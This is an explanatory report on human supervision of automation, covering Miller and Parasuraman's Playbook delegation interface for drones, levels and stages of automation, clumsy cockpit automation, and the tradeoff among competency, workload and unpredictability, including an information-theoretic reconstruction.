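# Competency, workload and unpredictability tradeoffs in delegating to automation

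## What does it mean to delegate a task to automation?

Delegating means giving a subordinate a task and some authority to decide how to do it. In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, the subordinate is often a piece of automation, such as an autopilot, a route planner, or the software that flies a drone. Delegating saves a person effort because the machine makes decisions the person would otherwise have to make, but it may make them in ways the person did not expect. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman based an account of interface design on this tradeoff. They argued that a human and a machine together can become more competent only if the person's workload, the unpredictability, or both increase. They proposed a way of giving orders, borrowed from team sports, that lets the person choose how much of each to accept.

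*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) illustrates delegation with the example of booking a trip. A traveller can simply tell an assistant to get her to Los Angeles on Monday, or she can also name the booking site, ask for a non-stop flight if there is one, and say that she needs a car and a hotel. The detailed instructions take longer to give, but the short one leaves nearly every choice to the assistant, so more of those choices can surprise her.

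### Supervisory control

Engineers call the general arrangement supervisory control. In the model that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, a human operator controls a physical process through a computer (described in Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, 2013). The operator sets goals, watches the process and sometimes steps in, while the computer does the detailed work, such as making the constant small corrections that hold an aircraft on its heading.

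Uncrewed aircraft show why a person cannot specify everything the automation does. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) reported that each drone then flying over Afghanistan fully occupied four to five controllers, many of them using a joystick. To reverse that ratio, a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, aimed to let one person control five or more armed drones in a realistic simulation. The designers had in mind operators who might also be flying their own aircraft. Nobody can steer five vehicles by joystick at once, and dictating every turn and sensor setting in some other way would also take more attention than one person has, so the operator has to leave some decisions to the machines.

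Not all tasks can be delegated to automation. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, argued that people will always keep the power to override lethal systems because commanders change their goals, friendly troops may be in the way, and events occur that the automation cannot handle. They expected soldiers to supervise robots while on the move and under fire, with a workload that changes quickly and without warning. No single level of delegation therefore suits the whole mission.

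### Levels and stages of automation

A level of automation is the traditional way to describe how much a machine does. Sheridan's scale ranks ten levels by who decides. At the lowest level, the person does everything. At level 7, the machine acts without needing approval but must report what it has done, and at level 10 it does not have to ask or report.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, added a second dimension by dividing the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The American missile-defence system THAAD, which Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo use as their example, has a good deal of automation in the first three stages, but a person controls the execution of the response.

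The stages matter because a machine's mistakes do more harm at some than at others. In an experiment by Ericka Rovira and colleagues, which Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe, participants had to pick the most dangerous enemy unit on a simulated battlefield and a friendly unit to engage it. Some received a list of possible pairings with facts such as distances. Others received advice: a ranked list, the top three choices, or the single best one. Correct advice made people faster and more accurate, and helped more than the plain list did. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell steeply with all three kinds of advice, but not with the plain list. It fell further when the aid was right 80 per cent of the time than when it was right 60 per cent of the time, presumably because people stop checking an aid that is rarely wrong. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo concluded that designers can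 automate the first two stages heavily but should automate decisions only moderately unless the machine is almost perfectly reliable.

Miller found both schemes too coarse. Sheridan's scale describes the relation between person and machine but not what the machine does, and the four stages only roughly group many specific tasks. Miller considers a machine more automated if it takes on a broader task, needs less approval, or controls more resources. A travel assistant who may spend $5,000 without asking has more autonomy than one who must check any sum over $100, even if both have the same instructions about the trip. A supervisor can combine these three dimensions freely, for instance by letting a drone choose its own route but requiring approval for the choice of aircraft. Levels are still in use, however. In *Designing by Degree*, a study of an uncrewed naval vessel, experts judged that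 using different levels at different stages of a decision best fitted real operations.

### Clumsy automation

Designers have commonly chosen a level of automation once, during design, and built it in. Problems with this appeared early in airline cockpits. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of crews at two American airlines who flew the Boeing 757, then a highly automated aircraft. The pilots liked flying it but had mixed feelings about the automation's effect on their workload. In a set of conference slides, *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener listed among the findings that workload might go up or down, and that crews spent less time with their heads up in the busy airspace around an airport. The new cockpits required less physical work but more planning and monitoring.

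Wiener used the term "clumsy automation" for automation that saves work when there is little to do and adds work when there is a lot. Slides from GSAW (2013), a workshop on satellite ground systems, quote his complaint that such automation "creates bottlenecks where pilots are least able to deal with them".

The standard example is the flight management computer, which stores an aircraft's route and can fly it. *Clumsy Use of Technology*, by Woods, Dekker and colleagues, also uses this example. At cruising height the crew has plenty of time to type in a route, and the computer then relieves them of hours of steering. Suppose an air traffic controller assigns a different runway during the descent. The crew must now look down, find the right page, enter the new approach and check it, while also slowing the aircraft, talking to the controller and watching for traffic. The level of automation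 is the same as during cruise, but using it now demands more work from the crew.

Pilots cope by temporarily using less automation. Aviation Safety's *Appropriate Automation* advises a pilot who receives a new clearance to turn the aircraft using heading mode, in which the autopilot only holds a compass direction, and to enter the new route meanwhile. If the pilot instead rushes to enter the route first, a wrong waypoint can send the aircraft off course. No single level of automation suits the whole flight. Gil et al. point out in *Effects of Modes of Cockpit Automation* that low automation may raise workload, while high automation may leave pilots unaware of what the aircraft is doing, especially in quiet phases of flight. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance* also describes the problem in nuclear plants, satellite control rooms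 and operating theatres, where peaks of work can overwhelm the people in charge.

### Adaptive and adaptable automation

If a fixed level causes the problem, the obvious solution is to let the level change during use. The two ways to do this differ in who makes the change.

Adaptive automation itself determines when to take over work or hand it back. *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) mentions phones that silence themselves when the calendar shows an appointment. With adaptable automation, the operator makes the change, as when a phone's owner mutes it before a meeting or a pilot drops to heading mode. The literature uses these terms loosely, and some writers define both together as automation that varies with the situation.

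Adaptive automation attracted the large budgets first. In the mid-1980s the US Air Force and DARPA began the Pilot's Associate, a set of programs meant to infer a fighter pilot's intentions and adjust the displays and the aircraft's automation accordingly. *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (Miller and Dorneich, 2006) puts the two original contracts at about $40 million each. The Army's helicopter version, which cost nearly $80 million, ended in 1999 with a year of flight tests in a modified Apache. The paper describes Clippy, the Microsoft Office paperclip that offered unsolicited help, as the most widely deployed relative of these systems.

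Miller had worked on most of these programmes, and one lesson he and Dorneich drew from them was that the crew need a way to instruct the system. Pilots were conservative and mistrusted it. In most versions they could authorise particular behaviours before a mission, and in the Army helicopter they could also do so in flight. A pilot could, in effect, tell the software that he did not intend to attack just then and that it should stop helping him do so. Miller and Dorneich compare this to dealing with a human co-pilot. Guessing the pilot's intentions was not enough, so an adaptive system became partly adaptable.

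### Delegation between people, and the play

Miller next modeled the whole interface on how people delegate to each other. He observes in *Delegation Architectures* that humans have spent millennia getting results through other people whose actions they do not directly control. For this to work, the supervisor must stay responsible for the outcome and be able to make her orders as loose or as detailed as she likes. The subordinate must know the job, and the supervisor must know his limits and give fuller instructions where she doubts that he can manage. They need a shared language for tasks and goals, so that a short order means the same thing to both. The supervisor must also hand over some real authority, or she saves no work.

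An order also establishes what the supervisor should watch for afterwards, because departures can only be identified against an agreed plan. *Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014) gives the example of anaesthetists who oversee several subordinates at once. They review the plans at the start, then hear periodic reports, and may be interrupted only for a significant departure from the plan.

Calling a play in American football is a compact example of delegation. The quarterback directs the attack while playing in it, so he has no time for long instructions. Instead, the team learns a book of "plays" in advance and he calls one by name. In a "Hail Mary", many players run as far down the field as they can and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The name fixes a goal, gaining a lot of ground, and a recognisable range of methods. Within that range, the players decide as the situation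 develops how many of them run, which paths they take, when the ball is thrown and who receives it. Carrying the ball forward on foot is outside the range, so no one would call it a Hail Mary even if it gained just as much ground.

A play, in Miller's sense, is a named task template for automation that fixes a goal and a limited range of methods and leaves the remaining choices open. An operator who calls the play without further instructions lets the automation make those choices, as long as the result is still that play. She can also narrow the play, as a football quarterback might by telling four players which paths to run. This takes her more time, but she knows more about what will happen.

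Miller himself points out a weakness in the analogy. A captain does not have to tell his team not to shoot the opposing players, even though shooting them might help the pass succeed, because players already follow many unstated rules and priorities. If the pass becomes impossible, a good quarterback will run with the ball because he knows that the team wants to gain ground more than it wants to complete that particular play. Machines have very little of this background. A drone may return to a set point when it loses its radio link, or raise an alert when its fuel runs low. Miller accepts that in any moderately complex system, combining explicit orders with built-in background behaviour will sometimes produce results the supervisor did not expect.

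### From tasking interfaces to Playbook

*A High-Level "Tasking" Interface for Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicles* (Miller, Pelican and Goldman, 1999) presented the idea in print, and prototypes for teams of armed drones and for small ground robots followed in 2000. Miller's group called the interface Playbook. By 2002 the design had settled into a chain of programs. The operator picks a play and adds any instructions she wants, expressed in terms of a tree of tasks that she and the software both use. A planner checks whether her order is feasible and fills in what she left out. Another program adjusts the plan as events unfold, and ordinary control software moves the vehicles.

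One prototype, which Miller's group developed with Honeywell, planned missions on the ground before take-off. An operator who wanted to disable an enemy airfield selected that mission, then had to supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. Miller reports that as few as five selections could produce a workable plan for several aircraft, and that an operator with more time or less trust could specify the mission in more detail, down to individual manoeuvres. The system was still incomplete, and his group was only beginning to adapt it for vehicles already in the air.

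Parasuraman's collaboration with Miller added experimental tests of the approach. In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested it on people directing several robots in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Miller and Parasuraman (2007) gave the fullest statement of the idea in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, published in *Human Factors*. They began by observing that people can rarely direct automation in real time as flexibly as they direct one another. They redefined a level of automation as a pattern of tasks, roles and permissions, and offered Playbook as a way for an operator to change that pattern at will. They also described the tradeoff between competency, workload and unpredictability that any such interface has to manage.

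## What does the three-way tradeoff claim?

Miller and Parasuraman's 2007 claim describes a tradeoff among the combined competency of the human and the machine, the operator's mental workload, and how unpredictable the automation is to the operator. In *Sub-patterns for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Miller (2016) wrote that a system can reach a given level of competency only through some mix of workload and unpredictability. An operator who hands some functions to a subordinate has less to do, but she can no longer be sure how the subordinate will carry them out. If she takes them back, she knows what will happen but has to do the work herself.

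Miller and Parasuraman drew the tradeoff as an adjustable triangle. Miller adds that better design can sometimes reduce workload and unpredictability together, which he compares to shortening the triangle's height. The comparison makes sense if competency is the base and workload and unpredictability are the other two sides. Sliding the peak left or right then lengthens one side and shortens the other, while lowering it shortens both and leaves competency unchanged. The triangle is only an illustration, though. Read literally, it would mean that workload and unpredictability always add up to more than competency, because any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, but there is no common unit for adding a pilot's effort to her surprise.

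The tradeoff is defensible as a claim about a given design and a given operator. Moving choices from the person to the machine then reduces the operator's workload but makes the system less predictable, and a system that must cope with more situations has more choices for one of them to make. Miller allows for better design, so he cannot mean that extra competency always adds workload or unpredictability. For example, a pilot whose runway changes has to type a good deal into the flight management computer to convey one small fact. A quicker way of entering it would save work without making the aircraft's path any less certain, and a designer could then make the system more competent and leave the pilot no worse off.

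### The two-way version

In the same year, Parasuraman published a simpler tradeoff with Michael Barnes and Keryl Cosenzo of the US Army Research Laboratory. Their paper, *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, contrasts automation that the system switches on with automation that the user switches on. A user who gives the command will presumably find the system less unpredictable, but deciding when and what to automate adds to her workload. The paper cites Miller and Parasuraman for this tradeoff but leaves out competency.

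The tradeoff has to include competency because a useless system can minimize both workload and unpredictability. A drone that never leaves its hangar, for example, needs no supervision and never does anything unexpected. The three-way version handles this case by comparing only systems that do the job equally well.

The two-way version is also narrower, since it covers only the decision to turn automation on or off. A pilot who engages the autopilot herself knows when it took over, but she may still be surprised by how it flies the route. In the three-way version, that surprise also counts as unpredictability. An experiment on who should switch the automation on therefore tests only part of Miller and Parasuraman's claim.

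### Measuring competency and workload

Competency is how often the human and machine together do the right thing, and in how wide a range of situations. An experimenter can measure it by giving the pair a range of situations and counting the correct outcomes. The experimenter has to score the pair together because a good machine helps little if the operator overrides it at the wrong moments.

Whether a more automated system rates as more or less competent can depend on the situations used to test it. Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction*, reviewed 14 empirical studies, most of them on cars and aircraft. They report that higher levels of automation speed up the detection of faults that the designers planned for, but slow it in new situations or when the automation itself fails.

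Workload is the mental effort that the operator spends on instructing, reviewing, monitoring and correcting the automation, and on her other duties. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate factors such as mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. They can also give people a second, less important task to do at the same time. Attention is limited, so people do worse at the second task as the main one becomes more demanding. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report that David Kaber and a colleague used this method in a target-acquisition task and found that people did better at the main task when the computer's help depended on how they were doing at the second.

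Workload can also be measured physiologically, since mental effort widens the pupils and makes the heartbeat more regular. Brian Hilburn and colleagues recorded both in military air traffic controllers, who had a decision aid for planning the best aircraft descent paths. Workload was lower when the aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it was on all the time or only in light traffic. Physiological signals also respond quickly, whereas Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo point out that measures based on performance can lag by tens of seconds to many minutes. However, nobody had yet shown that the physiological equipment would work reliably in the field.

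These measures do not always agree. Saghafian and colleagues cite one study in which operators rated their workload lower when they controlled the automation. In another study, which combined ratings with objective measures, workload was lower when the automation adjusted itself. A researcher who used only one kind of measure could find support for either arrangement, depending on the measure.

Any of these measures also has to cover the whole job. Giving a short order nearly always takes less effort than giving a long one. But if the operator then spends ten minutes trying to work out what the drone is doing, those ten minutes count toward the short order's workload, and a study that stops measuring when the operator presses "send" will miss them.

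### Measuring unpredictability

Unpredictability is the degree to which the operator cannot foresee what the automation will do. An experimenter can measure it directly by pausing a simulation at unannounced moments and asking the operator questions such as which way the drone will turn next, which vehicle the automation will send, or when it will hand the task back. The experimenter then resumes the simulation and compares the answers with what happens.

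Measured unpredictability depends on how detailed the questions are. Most operators could say that a drone ordered to photograph a bridge will fly to the bridge, but far fewer could name the route. Measuring whether unpredictability has risen requires equally detailed questions before and after the change, and they should cover the details that affect the operator's decisions. For example, a supervisor needs to foresee the drone's route if other aircraft are nearby, but may not need to if the sky is otherwise empty.

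Researchers can also record surprises, for instance by having operators press a button when the automation does something they did not expect. This interrupts the work less than stopping the simulation does, but it records only the surprises that operators notice. An operator who is busy on the radio may miss an odd turn. If the automation doesn't show what it is doing, operators will record few surprises even though they could not have predicted any of its actions.

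Neither method appears among the main measures that Saghafian and colleagues list for their 14 studies. The list includes brain and heart recordings, muscle activity, task performance, workload ratings, acceptance questionnaires, perceived risk and perceived control. Researchers in this field often report trust and situation awareness (how well a person understands what is going on around her), which could be mistaken for measures of predictability.

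Trust is a poor substitute for unpredictability in the tradeoff. Miller's *Trust and Delegation* uses John Lee and Katrina See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in an uncertain situation. By that definition, a person can trust a subordinate completely without knowing how he will do the job. Many people trust a taxi driver in a strange city without knowing the route. People can also distrust a machine because they know what it will do, such as a phone that always changes a friend's surname to the wrong word.

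Situation awareness is closer, but the usual questions are about the world, not the machine. In an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, each participant supervised a drone and a ground robot on a simulated reconnaissance mission. During the mission, they answered yes-or-no questions about what they had perceived and understood, such as how threatening different enemy units were. They also had to spot changes to the icons on a map. A participant could have done perfectly on both tests without knowing where the robot would go next.

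### The argument step by step

An example from Miller's 2005 paper, *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, illustrates the reasoning. "Overfly target" is a play that sends a drone to photograph something. Its steps include taking off, flying to the target and taking the picture.

Suppose the system can carry out this play only with one aircraft on one fixed route. It fails whenever that aircraft is under repair or a storm lies across the route. To succeed in those cases too, it needs alternatives, such as flying around the storm or requisitioning an aircraft that is already airborne. Handling more situations correctly therefore requires more varied behaviour.

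The operator or the planning software then has to choose among the alternatives each time. The operator can pick the aircraft and order the flight one waypoint at a time, which takes effort. Or she can order only "Overfly target" and let the software choose the aircraft and route, but then she may not foresee its choices.

The argument does not apply to every improvement in competency. Competency and variety are linked when the system becomes more competent by coping with new kinds of situation. But a sharper camera makes the system more competent because more of the photographs are usable, while the drone flies exactly as it did before, so neither the operator's workload nor her uncertainty has to increase.

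It also leaves out the designer, who can settle a choice years in advance by writing a rule, such as always sending the nearest available aircraft. An operator who knows the rule and can see where the aircraft are will foresee the choice without making it. So the argument can show only that she *may* not foresee what the machine does.

The operator can also give up competency. In his 2016 paper, Miller compares instructions that state a goal with instructions that list the actions to take. A list of actions makes the subordinate more predictable, but the plan breaks down more easily when circumstances change. He suggests that listing actions suits problems where upsets are rare or failure is acceptable. An operator who already has a standard list of actions could therefore have both low workload and low unpredictability if she accepted a system that fails more often when something unusual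 happens.

The choice is hard to avoid when a vehicle loses radio contact with its operator. Some vehicles then stop or go into a safe state, so they do less of the job. If the vehicle must carry on, the designers can let it decide more for itself, which makes it less predictable while it is out of contact. They can also have the operator plan and authorise more before the mission. Her total work may be much the same, but she does more of it beforehand, when she may be less busy.

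### Adaptive and adaptable designs as the two ends

With adaptive automation, at one end of the tradeoff, the operator spends no effort deciding when tasks shift between her and the automation, but she may not foresee the shifts. Adaptable automation is at the other end. She decides on each shift herself, so it cannot surprise her, but she has to make time to do so.

Many designs fall in between. Miller lists several degrees of authority that a supervisor can grant. With "approval" authority, for example, the subordinate must submit a plan and wait for consent, while with "override" authority it can go ahead unless the supervisor steps in. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend two similar arrangements for soldiers who supervise robots, at least at first. The system could ask permission to switch on some automation, which adds a decision to the soldier's work. Or it could announce that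 it will do so unless the soldier objects, so that he only needs to notice the message. Either way, he learns of the change before it happens. For safety and crew protection, however, they would let the system respond without permission.

A crew can delegate different jobs to the same cockpit software in different ways. Miller's 2016 paper describes two functions of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an Army helicopter system whose flight tests ended in 1999. When the helicopter met an enemy, one function worked out nearby places where the helicopter would be hidden and safe from fire. The crew authorised this before the mission and could not interrupt it. Miller rates the software's autonomy as very high, but the task was very narrow. The software only recommended places, and the pilots decided whether to fly there. The crew could have died if a recommendation came late, so there was good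 reason not to make the software wait for permission.

The software also prepared a report of the contact for headquarters, which mattered less to the crew's survival. It usually let them review and edit the draft before sending it. Before the mission, they could also authorise it to send such reports by itself under certain conditions, such as when they were too busy to review them. In Miller and Parasuraman's terms, the crew normally accepted some workload in exchange for a predictable report, but could arrange to avoid that workload by accepting a less predictable one.

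Miller hypothesizes that the amount of instruction also depends on how far away the supervisor is. A supervisor who is close by would give few instructions because she can step in if something goes wrong. As the distance grows, she would specify more in advance. When she is very far away, she would know too little about the situation to give detailed orders and would have to leave more to the subordinate. A supervisor could therefore give a short order either because she is nearby and plans to keep watching, which is work, or because she is far away and has accepted that she will not know what happens.

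### Billings and Woods's warning

In 1994, Charles Billings and David Woods, who both studied automation in aviation, warned that truly adaptive systems might cause problems because the user might not be able to predict their behaviour. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo extend this warning. Automation can leave an operator with a poor grasp of the situation because she no longer does the task herself. If it also switches on when she does not expect it, her grasp may get worse. They add that a system meant to reduce workload may increase it.

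This last possibility complicates the triangle because unpredictability can itself create workload. A pilot who cannot tell when the automation will take over may have to keep checking who is flying, so a designer who gives the machine more freedom could increase both. Conversely, an operator who takes a minute to read the machine's plan may avoid several minutes of confusion later. Workload reliably falls as unpredictability rises only when the operator can tolerate not knowing what the machine will do. A supervisor of ten cargo drones may well be able to, but a pilot on final approach cannot.

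One reply to Billings and Woods is that adaptive systems have done well in simulators. In the reconnaissance experiment with the drone and the ground robot, some participants identified every target themselves. For others, software took over this task at a set point in the mission. In the adaptive condition, the software came on only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map. After the point where automation could start, people with either kind of automation noticed more changes than people without it, and those with the adaptive kind noticed the most. Results were similar for the questions about enemy threats. Participants rated their workload lower with either kind of automation than without it.

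These results count against the fear that adaptive automation must leave people more confused or with a heavier workload. Nobody asked the participants to predict what the software would do, so the results provide little evidence about whether they could. The adaptive behaviour was also very simple, with a single aid that came on when a score fell below a threshold. An aircraft in which a dozen functions might pass between person and software would be a harder test. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo caution that it is unclear whether the simulator findings would hold in practice.

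More recent evidence has the same gap. In *Teaming with Technology*, Johnson combined experiments and quasi-experiments from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduces workload, with moderate gains in performance and safety. Trust developed more healthily when a change in the operator's state or an event in the task triggered the automation and the system made the change transparent. This suggests that explaining a change matters. But the outcomes Johnson lists are performance, safety, workload, trust and learning, and an operator can do well on all of them without being able to predict the next change.

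Miller and Parasuraman's remedy is delegation, which puts the operator in charge of the changes. This accepts Billings and Woods's point but adds to the operator's workload instead. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe the resulting challenge as letting the operator decide how to use the automation without creating so much work that she loses the benefit of delegating.

### A formal version of the argument

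We can state part of the argument exactly using information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and messages. The following reconstruction is original to this report and does not come from Miller and Parasuraman.

Let B be what the automation does, N the instruction the operator gives, and M what she already knows, including her training, what her displays show and what she can see of the situation. The entropy H measures uncertainty in bits, which are roughly the number of yes-or-no questions a person would need to ask to find out the answer. Eight equally likely routes, for instance, amount to three bits. A vertical bar means "given", so H(B | M) is the operator's uncertainty about the machine's behaviour given what she knows before anyone issues an order. Then

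H(B | N, M) = H(B | M) − I(B; N | M).

The term on the left is what the operator still cannot foresee after giving the instruction. The last term, called the mutual information, is the amount of uncertainty that the instruction removes. It has an upper limit:

I(B; N | M) ≤ H(N | M).

In words, an instruction cannot settle more than it contains. If the operator only ever chooses among four equally likely commands, her command can remove at most two bits of uncertainty about what the machine will do. Putting the two lines together gives a floor under the operator's uncertainty:

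H(B | N, M) ≥ H(B | M) − H(N | M).

So, all else equal, an operator who gives less informative instructions cannot reduce her uncertainty as much. The formula does not imply that a longer order will help. She could dictate a page about the camera settings and still not know which route the drone will take.

Competency enters through H(B | M). A system's behaviour becomes more varied as it masters more situations that call for different responses, but the operator's uncertainty may not grow with it. If she can see the situation and knows how the machine responds to it, she can work out what it will do, and H(B | M) stays close to zero however many situations it handles. The three-way claim therefore needs an additional premise, that the machine acts on something she does not know, such as a sensor reading she has not seen or a calculation she cannot do in her head. This is common, because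 people often install automation to take in or work out more than they can.

When H(B | M) is fixed, the equation describes an exact tradeoff, because the uncertainty that the instruction removes and the uncertainty that remains add up to that total. But H(B | M) can change, since training the operator or giving her a display of the machine's plan adds to M and can lower her uncertainty without a longer instruction. The equation therefore gives no reason to think that workload and unpredictability always sum to a fixed amount, although learning the system and reading the display also take effort.

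Bits also don't measure how much effort an operator feels. Deciding whether to fire a missile conveys only one bit but may be the hardest decision of an operator's career, while copying a long list of coordinates conveys far more information and requires little thought. A badly designed interface can also make someone press thirty keys to convey something she could have said in two words. The formula puts a limit on what a short instruction can achieve, but only an experiment can show how tiring an instruction is to give.

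H also does not depend on whether the machine's choice is good. If the software sends the drone around a storm the operator didn't know about, the route is unexpected but better than the one she expected. A drone that takes the same bad route every time is perfectly predictable. H counts good and bad surprises equally, though the difference matters a lot to someone in charge of a mission.

The formula describes an ideal operator who remembers everything she knows and draws every conclusion from it. Real people forget and misjudge, so they will usually be more uncertain than the formula requires. An experimenter can measure how much more by pausing a simulation repeatedly and asking the operator for the probability of each thing the machine might do next. The score at each pause is −log₂ p, where p is the probability she gave to what actually happened. It is zero if she was certain and right,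 and three bits if she gave that outcome one chance in eight. Averaged over enough pauses, the scores measure how unpredictable the machine actually is to her, in the same unit as the formula. In the long run, the average cannot fall below H(B | N, M).

### What would count against the claim

To find a counterexample, researchers would have to measure all three quantities in the same experiment. Suppose they compare two versions of a system, one of which leaves more choices to the machine. With both versions, operators have the same training and displays and face the same situations, including some that the designers did not plan for. The results would contradict Miller and Parasuraman if operators using the more autonomous version succeeded at least as often, did less work over the whole mission and predicted the machine's actions just as well.

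Extending the system to handle situations in which it used to fail, without raising either workload or unpredictability, would also damage the claim. The improvement would have to come from new behaviour, because one that came from a sharper camera would not count against the claim. In either experiment, "just as well" has to mean more than the lack of a statistically significant difference, because a study with twelve participants can easily miss a real increase in surprises.

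A test of the claim has to keep the training and displays the same, because Miller allows that better design can lower both workload and unpredictability. If they varied, a defender could attribute any contrary result to better design, and no evidence could count against the claim. Researchers also need to agree before the experiment on what counts as a change in design and what counts only as a change in who makes the choices.

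The claim concerns what a designer has to give up to make a system accurate, so some findings that look like counterexamples are not. *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gajos, Everitt and colleagues, 2008) examined the separate effects of predictability and accuracy in software that rearranges itself to suit its user. Users were much more satisfied when the software was more predictable and more accurate. Greater accuracy also improved their performance and led them to use the adaptive part of the interface more. The study shows that a system can be both accurate and predictable, but the experimenters varied accuracy to see its effects, not to find out what a designer gives up to achieve it.

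In a study by Jürgen Sauer and colleagues, which Saghafian and colleagues describe, operators who controlled the automation reported lower workload than those whose automation adjusted itself. The two-way tradeoff predicts the opposite. The three-way version can accommodate the result, because overall performance was better when the automation adjusted itself, so the operators in control may have given up some competency. That is a fair use of the third term, but it also makes the claim easier to defend. With three quantities, almost any result leaves one of them worse, and a study that measures only two cannot refute the claim, because the third may have worsened.

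## How does the detail in a play change workload and predictability?

The detail in a play is the number of open choices the operator settles when she calls it, leaving the rest to the automation. Each choice she settles adds some workload and usually makes the automation more predictable. But more detail does not always produce a better plan, and she has other ways to find out what the automation will do.

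### The task hierarchy

An operator can vary the detail of a play only if she and the software divide the job into the same parts. Miller and Parasuraman therefore argued that delegation needs a shared task hierarchy, a tree that breaks a task into subtasks and alternative methods. The broadest task is at the top, and some of its subtasks have smaller tasks below them. Calling a play means picking a task in the tree.

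In Miller's simplified tree for "Overfly target", the steps of the play form the second level. Only "Fly to target" is broken down further, into the task "Fly to waypoint", which the drone repeats until it reaches the target.

The operator can give orders at any of these three levels. At the top level, she commands only "Overfly target". At the middle level, she orders the software to get an aircraft into the air and then commands "Fly to target". The planner still chooses the aircraft and the route, but she decides when each stage begins. At the bottom level, she gives the waypoints one at a time, so a route with ten waypoints takes ten commands. In the RoboFlag game, Parasuraman and colleagues gave people a similar choice between plays and waypoints.

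Giving orders at the lowest level also leaves the software without information about the purpose of the flight. If it has only the next waypoint and a storm blocks the way, it cannot look for another route to the target, because the operator has not specified a target. She can avoid this by calling "Overfly target" and specifying the waypoints as part of that call. This takes about as much work, but the planner can now warn her if her route will not reach the target and suggest one that will.

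### How the planner completes an order

In the prototype that Miller's group built with Honeywell, the operator sets up an airfield mission on a screen by picking the mission and supplying its four locations. Miller explains in *Delegation Architectures* that the shared tree already specifies that such a mission has an approach, an attack and a departure, and may also need an attack on the enemy's air defences, so the operator does not have to specify any of this.

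For each task, a menu then lets her either leave the planning to the software or open the task and specify it further. If she opens the approach, for example, she can choose whether the aircraft fly in formation or spread out. In both cases the approach must include a take-off and at least one flight to a location. The menus offer only options feasible at that moment. She can continue down the tree to manoeuvres that the aircraft's own control software can carry out. Once she has supplied the four locations, she can press "Finish Plan" at any point.

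The planner treats whatever she has specified as fixed. If it cannot complete the plan, it reports the problem, such as a target too far away for the aircraft's fuel. If it finds a plan, it submits it for her approval. Some versions of Playbook waited for her answer, while others began carrying out the plan as soon as they submitted it.

Miller points out that the template for the approach lists only what every approach must contain and does not set a default way of flying it. An operator who doesn't change the template therefore can't assume that the aircraft will fly in formation. A fixed default would be easier to predict, since she would only have to learn it once, but the planner would then use it even when spreading out was safer.

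### Five ways of delegating

Picking a task from the tree is one of five ways Miller lists to instruct the software. Each has a matching duty for the subordinate, and an operator can combine them in a single instruction.

The shortest order states a goal, such as having a picture of a bridge by noon. The automation must achieve it by any available means or report that it can't. Such an order takes little effort to give, but it leaves every choice of method to the automation. Instead of flying, the automation might request a picture that another unit took that morning. Miller's prototype could not accept goals because its tree contained only actions. He thought a slightly different tree, with goals and plans on alternate levels, would solve this.

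A plan lists the actions to take. Writing a full plan is the most work, but the operator then knows what the automation will try to do, because it must follow the plan regardless of the outcome. She must also make sure that the plan will succeed, since a drone that flies the listed route but photographs only fog has still followed her instructions. Partial plans take less work. For example, an operator who calls a play names a broad task and leaves the steps to the software.

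In Miller's examples, a prohibition rules out flying through a particular valley or using a particular type of munition. A prohibition takes only a few words, but it guarantees only one thing about the plan and leaves the remaining options as open as before. The operator also has to think of the danger in advance.

A stipulation settles or narrows one of the play's open choices. Miller uses the word only for positive instructions, such as requiring the route to include a staging point, and counts prohibitions separately. The automation must comply with a stipulation or report that it can't. Each stipulation adds a little work for the operator, and an operator who stipulates everything ends up writing a full plan.

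Software can do some of the work of checking that a plan obeys all these rules. *Supervisory Presentation for Research, Information, Integration and Testing (SPRINT)* (Hughes, Rothwell and colleagues, 2015) describes SPEC, a tool that lets an operator write a mission's rules in English. SPEC converts the rules into temporal logic, a notation for what must happen and when, which beginners find hard to use. A second program then checks whether the drones' assignments and routes comply. The designers built SPEC around a convoy escort mission, in which drones look ahead along the road and scout alternative routes. With such a tool, an operator could learn before take-off that a plan breaks one of her rules, without reading the whole plan.

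The fifth method is to state priorities, which Miller calls a policy. It suits supervisors who must give orders long before they know what will happen. His group developed a policy system for allocating communications bandwidth on a battlefield. A commander might give requests for weather information an importance of 0.2, but raise this to 0.8 if the information is for a reconnaissance task, comes from a particular satellite and goes to a particular division. The software compares each request with the commander's rules, usually starting with the most specific, and applies the first one that fits.

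A few rules can cover any number of requests, so the commander does little work per decision. But she can't tell from her rules which requests will get through, because that depends on what else arrives at the same time and sometimes on her superiors. In one of Miller's diagrams, a commander gives a request an importance of 0.9, but her superior's rating of 0.5 replaces it. The software then averages the 0.5 with a rating of 0.7 from the next level up, for a final importance of 0.6.

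Miller expected that more specific instructions would usually bring a commander closer to the results she wants. He would also keep policies to cover unfamiliar situations. None of his systems supported all five delegation methods at the time. The mission planner accepted plans and stipulations, and the bandwidth system accepted priorities.

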